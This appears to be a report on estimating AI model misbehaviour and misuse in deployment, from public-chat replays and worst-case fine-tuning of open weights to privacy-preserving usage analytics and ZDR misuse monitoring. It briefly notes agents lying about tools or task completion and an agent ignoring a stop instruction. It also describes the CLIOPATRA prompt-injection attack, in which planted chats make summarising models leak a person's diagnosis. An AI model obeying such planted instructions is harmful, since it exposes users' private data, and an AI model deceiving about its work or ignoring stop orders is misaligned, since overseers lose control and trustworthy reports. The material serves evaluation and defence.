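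In the paper, forecasts from recent private chats had an average error of 1.75x. Suppose a replay predicts 20 bad replies per 100,000. An average error would mean a real rate as low as 11 or as high as 35 if the replay used private chats, and as low as 8 or as high as 49 if it used WildChat. Some errors were much larger. In the blog post, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11, so with a forecast of 20, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220.

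Even a forecast that is only accurate to within a factor of 11 is useful to an outsider, who has no record of how the previous model behaved. The rates in the study spanned four orders of magnitude, so such a forecast can still separate common failures from rare ones. The replays also showed GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator at about the real rate, although the conversations predate this behavior.

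WildChat is less helpful for choosing between two similar models. A buyer who relied on the replays would be wrong in more than a third of comparisons, while one who guessed would be wrong in half. The rank correlation in the blog post also supports this. It would be 1 if WildChat always put the models in the right order and 0 if its order were unrelated to the real one.

Outsiders generally can't read a model's private reasoning, but in the paper, hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as fact. The error for that behavior roughly tripled, presumably because the model's doubts often appear only in its reasoning.

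### Where the public chats fail

Forecasts were worst for six categories that mostly concern agents' behavior, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that "raw" errors were about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That figure can't be on the same scale as the averages in the table. These are six of the eight misalignment categories, so if their errors averaged 37x, the average for all eight would be at least 28x, but the post reports 3.6x. A few forecasts close to zero might explain the larger number, but the post doesn't give the calculation.

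Agents may still be the weak point, because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. The check also provides little evidence about agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far less of this kind of work than OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

An outsider would probably get somewhat worse results than OpenAI did. OpenAI ran the replays through the same safety software as the live product and used graders it had already validated. An outsider using the API may get different system prompts and filters, and has to write new graders. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other developers', because the WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT. They encourage other developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

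Anyone who forecasts from WildChat assumes that the unseen users resemble volunteers who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's results make this assumption tolerable for consumers who let the company use their chats. Nobody has tested the assumption for businesses with zero data retention.

### Fifteen models on the same conversations

Developers can't share their customers' private chats with each other, so they have had little chance to compare models on realistic use. WildChat gives them a common set of prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers, then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They didn't give it OpenAI's list of categories, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse.

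The researchers compared the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Petri generates multi-turn conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour from a model, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight. The scores came from an essay by Anthropic's Jan Leike, and the researchers had to infer some of the models' names from release dates. Eleven models appeared in both sets, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

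Such close agreement is odd, because one method uses everyday requests and the other uses elaborate traps. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right:

- Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. WildChat would then be a cheap guide to dangers that it doesn't contain.
- Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking says much about rare, serious misbehaviour.

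An auditor could test the second explanation by recalculating the Petri scores from serious failures alone. If the agreement disappeared, that explanation would probably be right. Release dates may also contribute to the agreement. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on almost any safety test, two unrelated tests could produce similar rankings. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would show how much of the agreement remains.

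The grader may also have favoured OpenAI's models, because it was itself an OpenAI model. The researchers repeated the grading with o3, and only five of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 also comes from OpenAI and could share the first grader's preferences. The match with Anthropic's scores is better evidence that any favouritism was small.

### Testing the worst case for open weights

A developer can't take a model's weights back after publishing them, so it needs to know more beforehand than how typical users will behave. OpenAI faced this problem when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that determined attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing or to cause harm. Testing only the released version would not show what the model could do after such retraining.

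OpenAI's staff therefore acted as the attacker, retraining a private copy of the model to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker would have skilled engineers, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

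The testers wanted to know how close the retrained copy would come to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the copy with other open models, since an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from a new release.

The retrained copy did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. It improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It barely improved in hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area, and the company released the weights.

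Testers can run a worst-case test without knowing the mix of users. They only have to assume that nobody outside will get more from the model than they did. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why that assumption could be wrong: their training data was limited, they used simple tools, and an attacker might gain more by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The assumption also weakens over time, because the 2025 weights will stay on people's computers while training methods improve.

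The team did not retrain the rival models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. That makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is a safer error than making it look like a smaller one. But Wallace and colleagues warn against judging releases only by what each one adds. If every developer is allowed to release a model three points better than the best open one, ten successive releases can raise the best score by 30 points, even though no single release looks important.

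### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the study's methods before the release. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its statement. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one comparison with an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

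METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The most important unresolved recommendation was to state clearly which results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

This gap is serious because a worst-case test is informative only relative to a limit. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a reader who knows only that o3 was "below High" can't tell whether it was far below or one test away. METR suggests that developers could at least show concrete thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

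Testing against an assumed attacker also misses some routes to misuse. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the result, which somebody else then misuses. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases. A worst-case test also does not cover ordinary mistakes. If a clinic runs gpt-oss on its own computers, the model could tell a patient to take the wrong dose, and a test of what attackers can achieve does not estimate how often that will happen.

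### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can learn from a small test even if it contains no failures, because some prompts came closer to failing than others. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produces a safe reply on the first try might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict how a model will behave across far more prompts than they test. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the bad response, track how the highest chances grow as the number of prompts rises, and extend the trend. The table gives a made-up example.

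| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces the bad response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros halves with each step, from eight to four to two to one. In general, if p is the chance for the riskiest of n prompts, the method assumes that

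−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n

which is a straight line on a graph. The tester finds c and d from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the example, d is about 0.30. A developer that ran each of its 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, yet by the time users had sent 100,000 prompts, one of them would probably fail every tenth time someone tried it.

A one-in-100-million chance is too small to measure by running a prompt repeatedly. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This method misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran each prompt 100 to 500 times and counted harmful answers. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would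 produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

The main tests used prompts that one Claude model wrote to get dangerous chemical and biological information from others. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size for these prompts, 72% were within that margin, which is wide. A simpler statistical method did worse, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for this one.

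The method accounts for the size of a deployment, but it assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the users' prompts. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when this assumption is false. In the example, the trend implies fewer than one bad response on average if users send 100,000 prompts once each. If 1% of those prompts were of a kind the test didn't include, and the model responded badly to one in 50 of them, users would see about 20 bad responses. The team suggests drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but both require logs that the tester lacks.

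### Using an unsafe copy to find rare answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure, with less computation, the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer. The researchers first asked five small open models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both looked safe when the researchers took only each model's most likely answer, which was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. But over 10,000 tries per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%.

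Running every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so the team makes an unsafe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and corrects for the difference. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, the team has about a 95% chance of seeing none. Suppose the unsafe copy gives 250 harmful answers in 500 tries. If the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers, each one counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original is then 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000.

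This method uses the same reweighting that can correct a test with the wrong mix of people, but applies it to answers instead of prompts. It matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. It also depends on a grader that recognises harmful answers, and the team tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

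The team also found that the risk of a harmful answer can depend heavily on a question's wording. It had another model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, the estimated chance that Phi-4, another small model, would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer could measure the risk for its own wording precisely and still be wrong by a factor of 100,000 about the risk when a user asks the same question slightly differently.

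Testers can forecast some risks by testing many wordings of each question. In one study, researchers split 7,725 rephrased questions at random and used 30% of them to accurately forecast the highest risk among the rest. But nearly every original question had versions in both parts, so the result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar questions. It may not work for the new questions that new users ask.

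Newer work doesn't require access to a model's weights, but its test prompts are less like those of real users. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's prompts and responses to estimate the probability of rare outputs in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long answer is one in 100. Further stages reach rarer cases. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long output. But they generate the prompts with a mathematical procedure that picks words from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

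A tester could bring these methods closer to real use by applying them to public conversations. Angell and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, using prompts from a model of ordinary users. The forecast would then cover rare failures, but only among people who resemble WildChat's volunteers.

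## Can usage be measured without anyone reading the conversations?

A developer with a table of what its own users ask for, and how often, could check how closely WildChat's volunteers resemble them. Several systems now produce such tables without showing the conversations to an analyst. Anthropic's system relies on language models to leave out private details. Google has built two that add random noise to the counts, which puts a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one conversation. One of them also keeps the raw data where Google can't read it.

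### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built to learn what people do with Claude. Suppose someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord who won't return a deposit. Clio handles the conversation in five steps:

1. A small Claude model writes a short summary, such as "the user wants help writing to a landlord about a deposit". Its instructions tell it to omit names and other private details. It can also record other features of the conversation, such as the language.
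2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group, or *cluster*, with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

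Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude generate 19,476 chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, it got 84% right. The team thinks the drop is partly due to Claude's tendency to avoid such material. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Checking a system like this still requires people to read some conversations.

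To test privacy, the team used a model to search 5,000 real conversations for details that could identify a person or a small group. It found them in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

In a sample of one million conversations from Claude's consumer app, coding was the main use, and building web and mobile apps alone made up more than 10%. Clio also grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic found that they were working together to produce spam, which no single conversation would have revealed, and banned them. Other clusters showed that Anthropic's safety filters had wrongly flagged people asking for résumé advice or discussing combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer can turn these findings into test cases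 for its next model.

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio with fewer privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations. The published results exclude business customers, and even the safety runs exclude organisations with zero data retention.

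### Studies by outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research*, 2026). The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. That finding would be useful to a developer whose tests are mostly trivia and school exercises.

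The pilot also showed how hard it is to catch mistakes when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

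Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. It advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option. It also says the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic, so nobody should cite them for questions about how Claude behaved or how a user felt.

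Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic may end up in several clusters because Claude described it in different words. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

### Urania and differential privacy

Clio protects users only if its models follow their instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. *Differential privacy* is a property of the calculation itself. Imagine running an analysis on two sets of conversations that are identical except that one set contains an extra conversation. The analysis is differentially private if, for every possible set of results,

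P(results with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(results without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. P is a probability, because the analysis adds random noise and can give different results each time. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so the extra conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. An analyst who publishes several statistics about the same conversations has to add their ε values together. Further work on a result that is already private costs nothing.

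*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Clio-like system, built at Google, that meets this definition. The system adds noise when it calculates the centre of each cluster, so that no single conversation can noticeably move the centre. It then counts the conversations nearest each centre, adds noise to the count, and drops clusters below a minimum size. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to a model that writes the cluster's description. That model receives no conversations, so an instruction hidden in one person's chat cannot make it repeat another person's details.

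This protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on public chatbot conversations. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the Clio copy's topics at the weakest privacy setting, but only about 300 clusters and 8% of the topics at the strongest. Even the strongest setting has a total ε of about 5, so one conversation could make a result 148 times as likely.

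AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because a few common keywords are enough to produce a clear description. But when the judges scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The missing topics are the bigger problem for a developer looking for gaps in its tests.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack's AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the attack barely worked on either system, the results are little evidence of how much the noise helped.

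Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than to each person, so if someone has ten conversations about the same illness, the limit on what the results reveal about that person is ten times the stated ε.

### Why rare harms disappear from a noisy count

Liu and colleagues add random noise to each count, with the probability of adding x proportional to e^(−ε|x|/k), where k is the number of counts that one conversation can change. With five keywords per conversation, k is 5.

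If a developer analyses 100,000 conversations this way with ε = 1, the noise will be between −15 and 15 about 95% of the time.

| Content of the conversation | True count | Likely range of the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing computer code | 12,000 | 11,985 to 12,015 |
| Letters to landlords | 300 | 285 to 315 |
| A wrong dose of medicine | 4 | −11 to 19 |

The noise hardly affects the count for coding, but the developer can't tell four wrong doses from none. If the system publishes only noisy counts of at least 50, it will publish the count for wrong doses about once in 18,000 runs.

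A larger sample helps because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. In ten million conversations, the same harm would occur about 400 times, and the noisy count would probably fall between 385 and 415. The developer could also ask a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply gave a wrong dose. Each conversation would then change only one count, and the noise would nearly always shift that count by three or less.

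But the developer would have to think of the question in advance, and the model that answers it also makes mistakes. If that model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will add about 100 false alarms to the four real cases, and nobody can read the conversations to tell which are which. Even from an accurate count, the developer would learn only that the harm happens, not what the users had asked or why the deployed model got it wrong. To fix the fault, the developer would have to reproduce it with its own prompts.

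### One recording's path through Google's system

Urania limits what the published results reveal, but the company that runs it still has access to the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that removes that access. It uses *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose contents the operator can't read and whose code outsiders can check. Google calls the results "provably private insights".

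Suppose somebody uses the Recorder app on a Google Pixel phone to record a conversation with a builder, and has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The transcript may then take this path:

1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in a TEE. It checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the rules for using the data.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches the rules. They name the programs that may process it, the ε and δ those programs must use, and the number of times they may use it.
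3. Google stores the encrypted file on an ordinary server but can't open it.
4. When an analysis starts, the key service releases the decryption key only to the named programs, and only if they are running in TEEs.
5. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads the transcript inside a TEE and assigns it a topic, such as home repairs. The program then resets the model before it handles the next transcript.
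6. Several TEEs count the topics. Another combines their counts and adds the noise.
7. The key service records that the transcript has been used and lets the noisy totals out.

Google used the system to measure the distribution of topics in Recorder transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, say the published chart had an ε of 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two statements agree only if each person's phone contributes one upload to the analysis. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2026) still used Recorder as the example of real use when they presented the system in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* at a conference in June 2026.

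Anyone can rebuild the key service and the processing programs from Google's published code and check them against the public log. Phones upload data only if the log lists the software and rules they have received, so Google can't quietly give one person a weaker version. Outsiders can also see which privacy settings the rules require.

Outsiders still have to trust that Google deletes the data on time and that the chip maker isn't working with Google. Someone who controls the servers might also learn something from *side channels*, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to process it. The rules let Google change the question given to Gemma whenever it likes, which is safe for privacy because the noise protects the answer to any question. But proof that the right program ran doesn't show that Gemma labelled the recordings correctly.

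Google has extended the same components from counting to model training, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). The paper also lists services from Apple, Google and Meta that run large models for people's phones in TEEs or similar hardware. Noisy totals may be one of the few ways those companies can learn how such services perform.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can decrypt

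Researchers regularly find new side channels in TEEs. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes an extra layer of protection that still works if the hardware's security fails. Each phone encrypts its number so that Google can add the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold pieces of information that can decrypt only the total, with noise added. Google's earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, but this one needs only one message from each contributor.

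This approach is less flexible than the Recorder system, in which a language model reads the transcript on Google's server. Here the server never has readable text, even inside the TEE. The phone has to turn its data into numbers before sending anything, so any labelling depends on a model small enough to run on the phone.

Google plans to use the method with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports warnings about unwanted content. The company wants to measure how often the warnings are correct. Phones can easily count warnings, but encryption can't identify the correct ones, and Gascón and Raykova don't explain how a phone would determine this.

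### Extracting a diagnosis from Clio-style summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that an outsider can defeat Clio's layers of protection under some conditions. The attacker wants to learn a particular person's illness and already knows their age, gender and at least one symptom. The attacker has a list of possible illnesses, knows how the system works, can read its published descriptions and can open accounts to add chats. The attacker plants chats similar to the target's so that Clio groups them together. The planted chats contain hidden instructions that push the models to repeat the target's details.

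The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 WildChat conversations with invented medical chats and tried to extract the illness from 100 of the medical chats. Without seeing Clio's output, a language model guessed the illness correctly 22% of the time. The table shows the results when the attacker knew one symptom.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Illness found, with guessing allowed | Attacker confident enough to answer | Confident answers that were right |
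|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

An attacker who used a language model to interpret the descriptions did better, reaching 39% against the Claude version. The last column is the most worrying for a victim, because there the attacker knows when the answer is reliable.

The attack gets much harder as the data grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of illnesses extracted with confidence from the Claude version fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

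Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions that had revealed an illness, and it flagged none of them. More than half got the best possible privacy score. The checking model's explanation was often that age, gender and a common illness don't identify anyone. A stranger couldn't identify someone from those details, but they can be enough for a person who already knows whom to look for.

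The team also tried Urania as a defence. With Urania running on Claude at ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time on Claude and 100% of the time on Qwen. Both settings are far too weak for a serious privacy guarantee, so the test shows that noise helps but not how well a properly configured system would do. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop both Urania and the Recorder system, which compete with Clio's approach.

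### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the 2026 pilot's results before publication. In two weeks, they failed to identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster size substantially.

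The specialists worked from the published data, so their failure doesn't show that planted chats would fail. Anthropic argues that planting chats would be hard because it publishes the dates of a study only afterward, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Anthropic calls the attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward.

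Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also note that Anthropic itself has reported malicious users sending Claude very large numbers of conversations.

Anthropic's argument seems right for a large random sample. Suppose a study samples one in 100 conversations and the attack works on 2% of the sampled chats. The chance of success against a given target is then one in 5,000. The attacker would also have to plant about 5,000 chats to get 50 into the sample. But these odds come from the size of the sample, not from Clio's privacy checks. A study of a small group, such as people asking about one disease in one language, would be easier to attack and need stronger protection.

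### Leaks in quoted text

A summary can also leak private details without an attack. In *CanaryBench* (2026), Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 60% of 3,000 invented conversations. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one.

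Nearly every cluster in the study exposed somebody, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared in a summary. These results are consistent because each summary quoted few conversations, so most people were not exposed.

Mehta then suppressed clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. The leaks stopped, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The filter was written to match the format of the planted strings, so it was expected to catch them all. It would have missed the age, symptom and illness that CLIOPATRA extracts, because these have no distinctive format. Clio's descriptions are meant to generalise rather than quote, so the 50 leaks show the risk of careless summaries more than they estimate Clio's own leak rate.

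### Could these counts correct a test score?

The developer could use counts like these to calculate the weights for importance weighting, described earlier, if it sorts its test prompts and its users' prompts into the same categories. A fixed list of categories would work better than Clio's open-ended clusters, whose sizes change from run to run.

For common categories, labelling errors matter much more than privacy noise. Suppose a model fails on 30% of medical requests and 2% of others. Medical requests make up 10% of the test but only 2% of real use, so the model fails on 4.8% of the test and about 2.6% of real requests. Now suppose the labelling model recognises 90% of medical requests but also labels 3% of the others as medical. It will then label 4.7% of real requests as medical. Reweighting the test to match that share gives an estimated failure rate of 3.3%, which is too high but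 much closer to the true 2.6% than the original 4.8%. Privacy noise of 15 in a sample of 100,000 would hardly change the estimate.

Finer categories are harder to publish because each contains fewer conversations. For example, 20 topics, ten languages and three lengths make 600 combinations, so 100,000 conversations would average 167 per combination. Many combinations would be too small to publish, and the developer would have to merge them with others or leave them out. These small combinations may contain the unusual requests that are also missing from the developer's test.

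The counts may also under-represent heavy users. Google's system limits how many categories one upload can count toward. If the analyst doesn't set the limit, the software uses part of the data to set it at roughly the 83rd percentile of categories per upload. If each upload covered a week of one person's use, up to about a sixth of people could have part of their activity left out. That is acceptable for learning what most people do, but an error rate per request should give heavy users their full weight.

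The weights describe only the people whose data the system receives. The Recorder results cover users who turned on "Improve for everyone", and the published Clio results cover individual customers, so neither can show what a bank's staff ask a model.

Where such a system does have access, the developer may be able to measure errors directly, without the weights. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest putting a grader model inside the TEE to score the summaries that Recorder writes on people's phones. If the grader is accurate, this would give an error rate for real recordings, but only for the model already in use.

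The developer could simulate deployment before release without anyone reading the conversations, by running the new model inside the TEE on the same transcripts and grading its output there. Google's privacy guarantee would still hold, because it covers any processing done before the counting, as long as the software handles each transcript separately. The main obstacle is computing power. The Recorder system runs a model with four billion parameters on ordinary processors, and in 2025 Cheu and colleagues were still adding the graphics chips needed for models above 20 billion.

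## Can misuse be detected when the customer keeps the data?

The systems in the previous section count what ordinary users do. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a narrower system, meant to catch people who misuse a model through a business account, while the business keeps the prompts and responses. Both systems rely on stored conversations, which zero data retention (ZDR) had ruled out. A developer might also be able to check its pre-release tests against these systems, depending on what data they send back.

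### From the June rule to the November beta

The dispute began on 9 June, when Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect with Claude Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also called the rule a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

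Many customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still found the models hard to use, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms also face strict limits on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that these firms objected to who carried out the review rather than to the review itself.

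On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. The company said the system would let it look for misuse across many requests while still offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. OpenAI was already testing the system with a few customers, but The Next Web reported in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that the technical details were not public.

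Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Thirty days' retention remains the default. Customers on EFS control where their data is stored, but as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* pointed out, they must still store it for Anthropic's systems to monitor. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is therefore only partly right to describe EFS as Anthropic backing away from the retention rule under pressure.

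By December both systems were in use, at least on a limited scale. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) called the release a public beta for eligible organisations. The beta covered Anthropic's own platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service still to come.

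OpenAI had planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By late November, its developer documentation cited the white paper and listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. The listing doesn't show how many customers use the system.

### Why one conversation may not be enough

Both companies argue that some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from a student. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an attacker targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen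 passwords from one session to the next.

Stolen access is perhaps the best reason to keep a history. A thief using a bank's key to the model may send requests that each look ordinary, so the monitor has to compare them with the bank's usual requests. OpenAI adds the case of an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. A filter that receives only the latest action would have no record of that instruction.

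Checking an account's history can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a million accounts belong to attackers, each of whom asks all three of Houze's questions, and that 1% of honest accounts ask each question. A filter that flags every account asking the question about software weaknesses catches the ten attackers and about 10,000 honest accounts. If honest users' questions are unrelated, only about one honest account asks all three, so a monitor that flags accounts with all three in their history flags about 11, including the ten attackers.

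But some honest users also ask related questions because they work in security. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to engineers who ask all three questions as part of their job, the monitor flags about 1,010 accounts, and 99% of its alarms are false. A longer history helps the monitor notice attacks but doesn't necessarily make its alarms reliable, because someone still has to find out which flagged accounts belong to engineers.

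Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how well either system detects misuse. Anthropic's announcement says that data must be kept "for a meaningful period of time", but not how far back its monitoring looks. Help Net Security points out that this length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out.

Storing each customer's data separately may also make some attacks harder to detect. If a thief splits an attack between keys stolen from two customers, each customer's storage holds only part of the evidence. The monitor could connect the parts only by reading both stores together or by comparing the alerts from each. The AI companies say that their systems can link activity across accounts, but not whether they can do so when the accounts belong to different customers.

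### The two designs compared

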